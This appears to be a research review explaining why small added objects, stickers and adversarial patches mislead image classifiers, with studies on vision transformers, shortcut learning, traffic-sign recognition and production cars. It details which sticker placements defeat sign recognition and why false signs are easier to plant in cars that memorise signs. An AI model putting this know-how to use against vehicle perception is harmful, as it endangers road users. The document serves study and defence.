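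Most of the ball's effect seems to come from its presence rather than from hiding the head. The effect can be measured in logits, because the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits. In the original picture, "Joy" led "Excitement" by ln(92.9/1.8), or about 3.9. With the ball on the head, "Joy" had 30.2% and trailed by about 0.8, a shift of 4.7. The shift was still 4.5 with the ball immediately to the left of the face, and 3.9 with it to the right.

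This result comes from one picture, and the researchers chose the ball because they expected it to work. Emotion labels also have no clear right answer, and a rugby ball may be a reasonable clue to excitement. Doulfoukar and colleagues therefore ran a broader test on 25,869 images, pasting in a rugby ball, a soccer ball or a lotus flower at 17 positions. Each object was scaled to a fifth of the image's height. The lotus changed far fewer labels than the balls did. "Excitement" was the most common new label at seven positions for the soccer ball, four for the rugby ball and none for the lotus. Since the objects were equally tall, most of this difference probably comes from their content, though their outlines also differed.

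A search through many natural pictures can find more misleading ones. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used an automated search to find photographs that would make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong answer when pasted into other pictures. Of the 5,000 best photographs, 963 worked at least half of the time. Natural pictures were less effective when the true class and the chosen class were unrelated. For such pairs, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) reports that computer-generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the images, while natural ones usually did not.

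Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, generated images that looked like moths but were designed to mislead a traffic sign classifier. A driver would probably ignore one on a stop sign. With the larger moths, the classifier classified the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80". With moths of 32×32 pixels on a 256×256 image, about 1.6% of the area, the researchers found none that fooled the classifier.

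Small moths fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, more often when their position was also optimized. Each of the 50 tasks had its own picture and chosen wrong answer, and the aim was to produce 100 successful images per task. With moths of 32×32 pixels, about 1% of the image, five tasks reached that target when position was optimized and none did when it wasn't. With moths of 128×128 pixels, about 18% of the image, 49 tasks reached it with optimized positions, and the last produced 91 successful images.

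The moths worked best close to the features that mattered most for the correct class, so they probably hid useful evidence as well. Yakura and colleagues did not report a grey control. But covering part of a stop sign could cause many different mistakes, and there is no obvious reason it would make the sign look like a speed limit of 80 in particular. When a classifier reliably gives a wrong answer that someone chose in advance, the added content must be responsible for much of the effect.

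*Adversarial Patch* (2017) used added content that did not have to look natural. In its best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch on the table, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The researchers suggest that the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object, so it determines the result when the network has to give a single label.

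They also used a picture of an ordinary toaster as a control. For each size, they pasted either the patch or the toaster at random positions in 400 test images, and the patch was far more effective. A grey control shows only the effect of hiding part of the image. The toaster adds natural evidence for another class, so comparing it with the patch shows how much more a designed pattern can do. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) repeated the comparison with ten randomly chosen target classes and a different way of making patches. Its patches also did better than a plain picture of the target class.

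Newer classifiers can still be vulnerable to designed patches, but to very different degrees. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches made with CNNs on transformers that had to recognise people. Individual transformers missed from 40% to more than 99% of the people. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, missed 40.0%, while its counterpart pretrained on the standard version missed 66.4%. These figures include any people missed because the patch hid them.

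*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) comes closer to isolating distraction because it counts both all errors and those that match the class the patch was designed to produce. In one test with realistic-looking patches at random positions, 27.6% of the attacks caused an error and 24.4% produced the intended class. So about 88% of the errors were the intended one, which would be very unlikely if the patches worked mainly by hiding things. Using a heat map to choose the position raised both the error rate and the intended-class rate.

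Poor image quality can make the same patch more effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied ready-made patches to ten ImageNet classifiers, with and without added image noise. For ResNet-18, the attack success rate rose from 46.1% with the patch alone to 77–78% with noise added. Some of this increase may come from errors the noise would have caused by itself. But noise can also shrink the margin of a correct answer, as hiding part of the object does, which makes it easier for a patch to overcome.

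## Why can a small addition outweigh the rest of the object?

The printed toaster patch outweighed a banana that was in full view, so occlusion cannot explain its effect. In many CNNs, averaging is part of the explanation. ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid of cells, each holding a list of feature values. Global average pooling then replaces the 49 values of each feature with their mean. *Learning from Adversarial Features for Few-Shot Classification* (2019) describes this step as a mask that gives every cell the weight 1/(H × W), where H and W are the grid's height and width. The last layer multiplies the averages by a set of weights for each class to get the logits. Both steps are linear, so a class's logit is the average of the cells' scores for that class, plus a constant that can be ignored here.

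Suppose the object gives its true class 2 points in each of 20 cells, and a patch then covers four of those cells.

| What covers the four cells | True class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40/49 = 0.82 | 0 |
| Plain grey | 32/49 = 0.65 | 0 |
| A patch giving the wrong class 12 points per cell | 32/49 = 0.65 | 48/49 = 0.98 |
| The same patch, with each cell capped at 3 points | 32/49 = 0.65 | 12/49 = 0.24 |

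The average weights every cell equally but doesn't limit how many points a cell can give, so the patch's four high-scoring cells outweigh the object's sixteen remaining cells. A patch that covers k of the object's 20 cells needs more than 2(20 − k)/k points per cell to win, a threshold of 8 points with four cells and 38 with one. A four-cell patch beside the object, where it hides nothing, needs more than 10 points per cell.

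*PatchGuard* (2020) makes a similar point about networks in which each cell depends on only a small part of the image. To fool such a network, an attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high feature values, so some defences cap the evidence from each region or take a vote across regions. In ResNet-50, each cell depends on a much larger part of the image, so a patch can also change cells it doesn't cover. The example therefore probably understates how many cells a patch can affect.

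### How one tile can gain weight in a transformer

Average pooling fixes every cell's weight in advance, whereas a vision transformer computes its weights from the image. In each attention layer, every tile produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that tile i gives to tile j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

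Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tiles and the classification token. Tile i then receives the weighted average of all the values. With 196 tiles and one classification token, equal scores give each a weight of about 0.5%. If one tile's score rises by 8 and the rest stay the same, its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or about 94%. A patch can therefore do harm both by changing the value its tile passes on and by increasing the weight other tiles give that value.

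One key has to match many queries at once to affect the whole representation. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is possible when the queries point in roughly the same direction, because shifting the key in that direction raises its match with nearly all of them. The same shift would improve some matches and worsen others if the queries were spread evenly around zero.

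Lovisotto and colleagues tested this with artificial inputs. They changed a single token and measured how large the change had to be before at least 95% of the queries had 99% or more of their attention weight on it. Smaller changes were enough when the inputs were further from zero on average, when there were more tokens, and when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger entries. Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, for example, the product of the query and key matrices can stretch an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

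Lovisotto and colleagues then designed patches to raise these matches directly. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced ViT accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. Attackers usually make a patch by following the gradient of the classification error, but in these networks the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Ordinary attacks therefore make little use of this weakness, and tests that rely on them may make transformers look safer than they are. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) also attributes the strength of patch attacks to extra attention to the patch's tile, which steers the classification token.

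The same mechanism can help a transformer ignore damaged tiles. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 of similar size that they trained with the same recipe. They either corrupted randomly chosen tiles with severe noise, blur, weather and similar effects, or replaced one to four tiles with patterns optimised to make the network misclassify the image. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

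| Change to the image's 196 tiles | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tiles corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 tiles corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 tiles corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| One optimised tile | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Two optimised tiles | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Four optimised tiles | 87.2% | 100% |

One optimised tile did more damage to DeiT-small than severe corruption of the whole image. Attention maps for example images showed that the transformer gave little weight to corrupted tiles but more to optimised ones.

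Several tests support the idea that attention causes the extra vulnerability. Mixer, a network that also cuts images into tiles but has no attention, had an error rate of 31.4% with one optimised tile, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, which has small attention windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues also made the transformers more robust to optimised tiles by dividing the matching scores by a constant greater than 1 before applying the softmax, which rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 would cut the patch's weight from 94% to 22%.

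However, a patch may not need to take over the network completely. Gu and colleagues measured how sensitive the true class's score was to each pixel. In DeiT-small, the optimised patch accounted for 2.0% of the total sensitivity, about four times its share of the image, compared with 0.4% in ResNet-50. The other 98% of DeiT-small's sensitivity was outside the patch, though sensitivity is not the same as attention weight.

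### Cues that training rewarded

Neither mechanism explains why an ordinary object, not optimised to fool the network, would produce strong evidence for a particular wrong class, but shortcut learning may. Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on a cue that predicted the label in the training images but does not define the class. Training reinforces any feature that improves predictions, including accidental ones.

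Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured the effect of such cues with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures of cars in two classes, urban and country. Each picture also has a background and an extra object beside the car. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 averaged 98.3% accuracy when both cues matched the car, but 47.7% in the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

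If the two classes are equally common, an object that matches the class 95% of the time shifts the log-odds by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Suppose the visible parts of a car favour "urban" by 2.0 in log-odds, a probability of 88%. If a country object stands next to the car, the total becomes −0.9 and the probability of "urban" falls to 28%. This calculation is right for pictures like those in the training set, but wrong when the association no longer holds, which the classifier cannot detect from the picture alone.

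An emoji on a traffic sign could plausibly exploit learned cues in several ways, though this is inference, not a test result. Its outline is round, like a speed limit sign. A saturated yellow emoji could favour a class such as Germany's yellow priority-road sign, and a red one could add to the evidence from red rims. The eyes and mouth are dark marks on a light disc, rather like digits. A face could also activate features that a network learned from pictures of people before its training on signs, but it is harder to say which sign class this would favour. Shape does help to define a sign, so using the round outline isn't strictly a shortcut, but the classifier would be wrong to count the emoji's shape as part of the sign. Comparing a grey disc, a yellow disc and a yellow disc with a face, all in the same place, would help to separate these possibilities.

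### Size, position and content

The three explanations imply different effects of patch size. If averaging alone were responsible, a smaller patch would need much stronger features to outweigh the rest of the object, and natural content might never have features that strong. With attention, a single tile can have a large effect. A shortcut cue mainly needs to be large enough to recognise.

The evidence on size fits all three explanations reasonably well. ResNet-50's error rate climbs steeply between one and four optimised tiles, as averaging predicts. One optimised tile is enough to make DeiT-small misclassify most images. Natural corruption of about four tiles had almost no effect on either network, so a small area alone is not enough to cause many errors. The moth images that Yakura and colleagues pasted onto stop signs also failed to fool the classifier at the smallest size.

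The patch's position separates the explanations more clearly. In the pooling example, moving the patch off the object only raises the strength it needs from 8 points to 10. But Gu and colleagues found that in ResNets, patches worked much better near the centre of the image, even when the object was in a corner. They suggest that central pixels influence more of the network's units, an effect the pooling example leaves out. In DeiT, patches worked about equally well everywhere, as one would expect if any tile can attract attention from any other.

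A patch made to attack a transformer has to line up with the tile grid. When Gu and colleagues moved patches made for DeiT-tiny, a smaller transformer, sideways by 16 pixels, exactly one tile, the patches still caused errors in 29.2% of cases, but a one-pixel move reduced this to 2.5%. An attacker can partly avoid the problem by optimising the patch for an unaligned position. On DeiT-small, patches optimised this way caused errors in 47.9% of cases, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches. A real sticker will rarely line up with the tiles, so the aligned figures are probably too pessimistic for street scenes.

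Shortcuts should work in many positions unless the cue always appeared in the same place during training. The rugby ball that pushed EmoNet towards "Excitement" fits this, since its effect was similar whether it was placed on the face or to either side.

All three explanations predict that a patch's content matters more than its presence, but they differ on which content matters. In the averaging explanation, the patch must contain strong evidence for a wrong class. Random noise usually doesn't, and at medium coverage noise boxes harmed ResNet-50 no more than white ones did. In the attention explanation, the patch must produce a key that matches many queries. Heat maps by Gijzen and colleagues suggest that natural textures can also sometimes draw a transformer's focus, although the maps don't show its attention weights.

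A shortcut should keep its effect across pictures and across networks trained on similar data. The optimised tiles in Gu and colleagues' experiments hardly transferred to other images or models, so their effect probably depended on details of how one network responded to one picture. Shortcut learning better explains the rugby ball, whose effect carried over to many pictures. An ordinary emoji seems more likely to work through a learned association, amplified by averaging or attention, than through the precise matching that optimised patches achieve.

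### When a cue's influence leaves its original position

Once an added element has affected a classifier's early layers, correcting deeper layers at the element's own position may no longer help. Wang and Lu's subtitle describes classifiers that "keep using visual cues after they are removed". "Removed" here means that Wang and Lu erased the cue's trace at its original position partway through the computation. A cue deleted from the photograph beforehand has no influence, because these classifiers have no memory of earlier images.

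They ran the same network on two versions of each image, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first run's values at the cue's position with those from the second run, then ran the remaining layers. They did this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16.

Two quantities describe the result at each layer. Locality is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original position. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes:

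W = (z_with − z_swap) / (z_with − z_without)

Each z is the logit of the class the network predicted from the original image. Suppose this logit is 6.0 with the cue and 4.0 without it. If a swap in an early layer lowers it to 4.2, withdrawability is 0.9. If a swap in a late layer lowers it only to 5.8, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the cue's effect now comes from elsewhere in the network. Wang and Lu use the term "lock-in" for cases where withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

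The first figure in each cell below is for ResNet-50 and the second for ViT-B/16. Depth runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last.

| Dataset and cue | Locality fell before lock-in | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.7% / 88.5% | 90.8% / 93.1% | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | 79.6% / 82.9% | 86.2% / 89.4% | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Spawrious | 78.4% / 81.6% | 85.7% / 88.9% | 0.64 / 0.60 |
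| ImageNet-9 | 76.9% / 80.3% | 83.8% / 87.1% | 0.67 / 0.63 |

In most cases, the cue's influence spread to other positions before it reached the point where a swap could no longer undo it. This fits how both kinds of network mix information. *Patch-Fool* (2022) likewise reports that tiles in a transformer's later layers differ from the original image tiles because they contain more information from other tiles.

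Transformers inevitably lose some withdrawability, because a standard ViT computes its answer from the classification token, which Wang and Lu never swapped. Replacing image tiles after the last layer therefore cannot change the answer, so the informative result is how early lock-in happens. ResNet-50 is a better test of spreading because it averages over all positions at the end. At its last layer, withdrawability is exactly the share of the cue's effect on the logit that still comes from the cue's own cells. When lock-in lasts until that layer, at least 80% of a background's effect comes from cells that originally belonged to the object.

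Swapping random regions of equal size did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did replacing a background with another of the same type. Enlarging the swapped area delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it, so the exact depth at which lock-in occurs depends partly on how widely the cue's outline is drawn. Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5, which was about half of the candidates, so the percentages apply only to influential cues.

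The evidence for emoji and stickers is less direct, because most of the cues were whole backgrounds and only the extra object in UrbanCars resembles a small addition. Wang and Lu report that lock-in before any usable layer happened in 6.3% of all cases and was more common for small, local cues. A small object's influence may therefore be harder to remove at its original position than a background's.

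The proposed correction, Evidence Reset, intervenes before lock-in. During training, it uses the paired runs to find the layer where (1 − locality) × withdrawability is highest. At this layer, the cue's influence has begun to spread but can still be removed. A small network learns to predict this layer from the image and a mask of the cue. A second network then fills in the values at the cue's position from their surroundings, and the unchanged original classifier finishes the computation. When classifying a new image, Evidence Reset doesn't need a version without the cue, and it adds only 7–8% to the running time.

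On UrbanCars, Evidence Reset raised accuracy in the worst combination from 47.7% to 77.3%, while average accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 94.6%. The same correction at the best single layer reached 73.9%, so most of the gain came from the correction itself, and choosing a layer for each image added the other 3.4 points. When Wang and Lu judged accuracy by the extra object alone, choosing a layer for each image added 3.5 points for ResNet-50 and 3.1 for ViT-B/16.

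Wang and Lu also tried removing the cue from the image itself, which gave only 63.8% in the worst combination. They conclude that removing the cue from the input is not equivalent to correcting for it inside the network. This comparison is hard to interpret because the edited images must have differed from the cue-free images used for comparison. Their predictions were still 41% as far from the cue-free predictions as before the edit, although perfect removal should have reduced this distance to zero. A cleaner edit might have done better.

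Evidence Reset also needs a person or another program to supply the mask that marks the cue, which is a serious limitation when a sticker is unexpected. In a test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7% when holes covered 40% of the mask, but only to 80.9% when the mask was enlarged by up to 40%. The main Waterbirds results give 93.8% with a correct mask, so these drops are more informative than the absolute scores. A program that locates stickers for Evidence Reset should therefore draw its masks slightly too large.

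## What do stickers do to traffic-sign recognition, in tests and in cars?

Traffic signs come in a fixed set of designs, and two classes sometimes differ by a single digit. This makes it easier to work out which evidence a sticker hides on a sign than on an animal or a car.

Most tests use one of two older collections of sign photographs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,839 images in 43 classes. The American LISA collection covers 47 types of sign, but researchers usually use only the 16 most common. Current networks classify unaltered signs from either collection accurately. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained eight CNNs on each collection, and accuracy ranged from 96.1% to 99.4% on GTSRB and was above 99% on LISA.

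Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged sign photographs from around the world into a much larger collection, TS-1M, which has 454 classes and 1,267,558 images, including altered copies added to enlarge the set. After training on it, ResNet-50 classified 92.6% of the test images correctly and CLIP 95.3%. On crops smaller than 30×30 pixels, which are typical of distant signs, they scored 87.7% and 93.1%. TS-1M keeps signs in separate classes even if they differ only in a number, a direction or a type of vehicle, so it probably contains many more pairs of signs that differ in only one small feature. Its special test sets cover foreign regions, rare signs and tiny images, but not stickers or occlusion, so the evidence on stickers still comes mostly from the smaller collections.

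### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

Bayzidi and colleagues ran the broadest of these sticker tests. They trained eleven CNNs on clean GTSRB images: two VGG networks, Inception-v3, four ResNets of different depths and four wider or branched relatives of ResNet. They then added stickers to five types of sign: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. The stickers came from a pool of realistic designs, like those people ordinarily put on signs, and their patterns were not optimised to mislead a network.

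The researchers compared three ways of placing the stickers. First, they chose stickers and positions at random and averaged the results of 100 attempts. Second, they computed a saliency map for each image and covered its peaks. Third, they used the search described earlier, trying 100 random positions for each sticker, keeping the choice that raised the network's loss the most, and then repeating the process for the next sticker. The loss rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They averaged the loss over many photographs, so the search produced a single layout that would fit any sign of that type.

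Up to five random stickers, or about 20% coverage, did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the five signs. The searched layouts reduced accuracy the most for every type of sign, although they covered about as much of the sign as the saliency-guided layouts. For the children crossing sign, two or three stickers over the figures in the middle brought accuracy close to zero.

The same area of sticker can have such different effects because its placement determines how much of the digit it hides. In the earlier example, a round 30 sign has a radius of 28 pixels, and the 3 fills a box of 280 pixels. If five equal stickers together cover 20% of the sign, each has an area of about 99 pixels. One of them can hide at most 35% of the digit's box, but three side by side can hide all of it. Five stickers placed at random hide, on average, only about a fifth of the digit and a fifth of the rest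 of the sign.

Of the five signs, stickers disrupted recognition of the 30 sign most and the stop sign least. Bayzidi and colleagues attribute this to how widely the identifying features are spread across each sign. The searches for all the networks converged on the 3 in the 30 sign, but they did not settle on any particular feature of the stop sign, because a sticker on one letter leaves the other three and the octagon visible.

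The searched layouts also worked on networks other than the one used to find them. Averaged over the five signs, layouts found with ResNet-18 reduced that network's accuracy to 8.6% and the average accuracy of all eleven networks to 30.3%. Layouts found with Inception-v3 transferred worst, but still reduced the eleven-network average to 53.3%. The optimised tiles in Gu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, hardly transferred. The difference may arise because an optimised pattern depends on the details of one network, whereas a sticker over the 3 removes evidence that every network relies on.

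VGG16 and VGG19 were the most robust networks, and still classified 36% and 39% of the signs correctly with layouts made specifically for them. ResNet-18 was the most fragile. The gap between the saliency-guided and searched layouts also varied from network to network. One likely reason is that a saliency map measures the effect of a very small change to each pixel, while a sticker makes a large change to many pixels at once, so the map's brightest spot isn't always the most damaging place to cover.

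For the field tests, Bayzidi and colleagues put real stickers on signs and filmed them with a phone on the dashboard of a car approaching from 50 metres away. They compared the layouts they had found by search with two kinds of designed pattern, one from *Adversarial Patch* and the other from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which started much of the research on sign stickers. The table shows the accuracy on the videos, averaged over two networks for each sign except children crossing, which was averaged over three.

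| What was on the sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Ordinary stickers, searched layout | 0.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 29.2% | 67.1% | 100% | 72.0% | 1.1% |
| *Adversarial Patch* method | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |

The ordinary stickers impaired recognition the most while covering the least of the sign, 18%, compared with 20% for Eykholt and colleagues' method and 24% for *Adversarial Patch*. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that in real driving, covering the important features matters more than adding a conspicuous pattern. They believe that even the partial success of Eykholt and colleagues' method came from where it placed its stickers.

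That conclusion is plausible for these videos, because distance and motion would blur a finely tuned pattern. However, the search picked the most harmful stickers as well as the most harmful positions, and there was no grey control, so some of the effect may come from the stickers' content. The yield sign result is also hard to explain by hidden evidence alone. Accuracy fell to 2.6%, even though the sign is the only upside-down triangle in GTSRB and its outline should have been enough to identify it. The networks apparently made too little use of that outline.

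It is also uncertain how far the reassuring result for random stickers applies to other classifiers, given the very poor results in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. Bayzidi and colleagues also did not test materials such as fluorescent stickers, which can appear much brighter in camera images than the sign around them.

### Leaves, plain rectangles and two fragile networks

Eykholt and colleagues optimised black and white stickers under many real and simulated conditions so that the effect would survive changes in distance, angle and light. Their two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, became standard targets for later researchers to attack. LISA-CNN is small by current standards, with three convolutional layers and about 740,000 parameters, compared with 11 million in ResNet-18.

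Two recent studies of simple objects on signs tested only one network, LISA-CNN. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. A search tried different positions, sizes and rotations and kept the most confident wrong answer. The network misread 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf.

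| Sign | Leaves that caused an error | Wrong answers | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 of 3 | none | none |
| Stop | 1 of 3 | pedestrian crossing | 59% |
| Turn right | 3 of 3 | a different one for each leaf | 38–63% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 of 3 | signal ahead | 78–82% |
| Merge | 3 of 3 | pedestrian crossing | 97% |

Leaves affected recognition of the yield and stop signs least, and both signs have a unique outline. Merge, pedestrian crossing and signal ahead are all diamond-shaped warning signs in the United States, so they differ only in their symbols. All three types of leaf led to the same wrong answer on the merge sign, with almost the same confidence. This suggests that the leaves caused errors mainly by hiding the symbol, much as a sticker over the 3 does on a speed limit sign.

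These results are a poor guide to how often real leaves would cause errors, because the search put each leaf in the worst position that it could find. Some of the leaves also covered as much as half of the sign. The wind can blow a leaf onto any part of a sign, and Etim did not report how often a random position would cause an error.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* has similar limits. It tested whether black and white rectangles, placed in the same position on a stop, a yield and a merge sign, would make LISA-CNN misclassify all three. One or two rectangles did so in nearly every combination of colours, and a sign kept its correct label only twice in the whole experiment. But the stickers were digital, and the paper used only three photographs, from Google's Street View. The search for a "universal" position used the same three photographs as the test, so the result does not show that the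 position would work on a fourth sign.

In both studies, LISA-CNN's most common wrong answer was "pedestrian crossing", which accounted for five of the ten errors with leaves. This may be missingness bias, like ResNet-50's predictions of crossword puzzles and mazes. If so, the model's 97% confidence on a merge sign under a leaf is little evidence that the leaf looked like a pedestrian.

Pavlitska and colleagues tested whether the two standard networks are typical. They trained eight networks on both LISA and GTSRB: the standard two, a third sign classifier, and five general-purpose CNNs of similar or smaller size, including ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. They optimised a faint pattern and a more visible one to make each network mistake a stop sign or a speed limit sign for another sign of their choice. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool and gave the wrong class the highest confidence. The general-purpose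 networks were much less vulnerable, although some, such as ResNet-18, still made the intended mistake.

The researchers also printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and filmed them as the camera moved closer. They used these videos to test only the three networks designed for signs. The attack success rate counts only answers that match the wrong class the researchers had chosen.

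| Network | Training data | Faint pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Third sign classifier | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| Third sign classifier | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The same LISA-CNN design was completely vulnerable after training on LISA but resisted the faint pattern almost entirely after training on GTSRB. The small size of the LISA dataset, which has fewer than 7,000 images in the version used here, may therefore explain the vulnerability as much as the small network does. The comparison rests on only a few signs, and the last row shows that a network that fully resists one pattern can fail completely on another. Still, results that come only from LISA-CNN trained on LISA, as in the leaf and rectangle studies, probably exaggerate how easily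 a modern classifier would fail.

### What the outline can and cannot do

In several of these tests, networks still recognized the stop sign despite the stickers because of its distinctive outline. But a network that relies on the outline may mistake anything with the same shape for a stop sign.

In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, a small study, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) tested a detector, a program that locates and names the objects in a full scene. It identified red octagons with a fast-food chain's letters in place of "STOP" as stop signs with more than 80% confidence, and did the same for a green octagon with the word "STOP". The detector had learned only four classes (traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed limits), so it had never needed to read the word to tell them apart.

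The same detector could miss a stop sign when snow hid the upper part of the octagon, even if the total coverage was fairly low. The same amount of snow at the bottom did not have this effect. A person could still read the word in either case. The detector seems to have relied mainly on the sign's outline.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, compared people with detectors more directly. They generated pictures based on a stop sign, each missing one feature, and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. Without the text, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of cases, while the detector still reported one in 82%. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the detector. Because the generator had optimised these pictures to trigger a detector, the percentages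 do not describe ordinary altered signs. But as with the fast-food octagons, people relied most on the word, while the detector relied more on shape and colour.

Classifiers can also misread a sign when its symbol is left visible. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their patches to the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them. Their best success rate at fooling a classifier was above 90%, though this is not an average over all networks and conditions. The patches also worked on printed signs from various distances and angles. Bayzidi and colleagues found almost no effect from the *Adversarial Patch* method, which also left the important features in view. The two results are compatible if a pattern designed for a sign classifier can survive printing but a more general one cannot. Ji and colleagues designed their patches to cause errors,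 which is not the aim of someone who puts up ordinary stickers.

None of these studies reports separate results for emoji. An ordinary emoji sticker has more in common with the stickers in Bayzidi and colleagues' pool than with a designed patch, so their results are the best available guide. On that evidence, one emoji on the rim of a 30 sign would usually do little, while one that hides the 3 would probably cause an error. Whether a yellow face does more harm than a plain disc of the same size remains untested on signs. (An addition that turns the 3 into an 8 is a different matter, because it changes what people read as well.)

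### Does a fooled classifier mean a fooled car?

A car's camera records many images of a sign as the car approaches, and the software can combine them. A high error rate on single images therefore doesn't show what the car will do.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They do not reveal which result belongs to which car. One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. The researchers put designed sticker patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs to make the cars miss the signs altogether. They used three published methods, RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE.

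Because the inner workings of commercial systems are secret, the researchers optimised each pattern on one of two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. Five pairs of car and sign, three methods and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when it should have.

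Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of the three runs. The other two worked every time, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for patterns that had to transfer to an unfamiliar detector.

Three runs are too few to show whether any single combination works, because a pattern that worked half of the time would still fail all three runs 12.5% of the time. But twenty-eight combinations failed all three, which is much stronger evidence that the patterns rarely transfer to these cars. One of the two successes came from RP2, for which the original work had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%, so a commercial system can be more vulnerable than the academic detectors.

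### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. For example, a speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the sign's former position. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers call this "spatial memorization".

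This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign during its approach. If an attack hides the sign with probability hᵢ at chance i, and the chances are independent, it has to succeed every time:

P(sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

A false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car accepts it with probability aᵢ at chance i, then

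P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

A car with memory may get 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and it remembers a sign after detecting it once. A pattern that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it for the whole approach only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. A false sign that the car accepts 10% of the time at each chance is accepted at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of approaches. The hiding pattern is therefore much less effective than the false sign against this car, even though it looks nine times as effective in tests on single images.

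A slower car has more chances to memorise a sign. The approaches in the test began about 50 metres from the sign, which a car covers in around 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, it gets about 22 chances in the parking test and four on a normal street. With four chances, the 90% pattern would keep the sign hidden 66% of the time, and the 10% false sign would appear 34% of the time. The slow test may therefore have made the cars look more resistant to hidden signs than they would be on the road, though a system that can memorise a sign in much less than a second has more chances at any speed.

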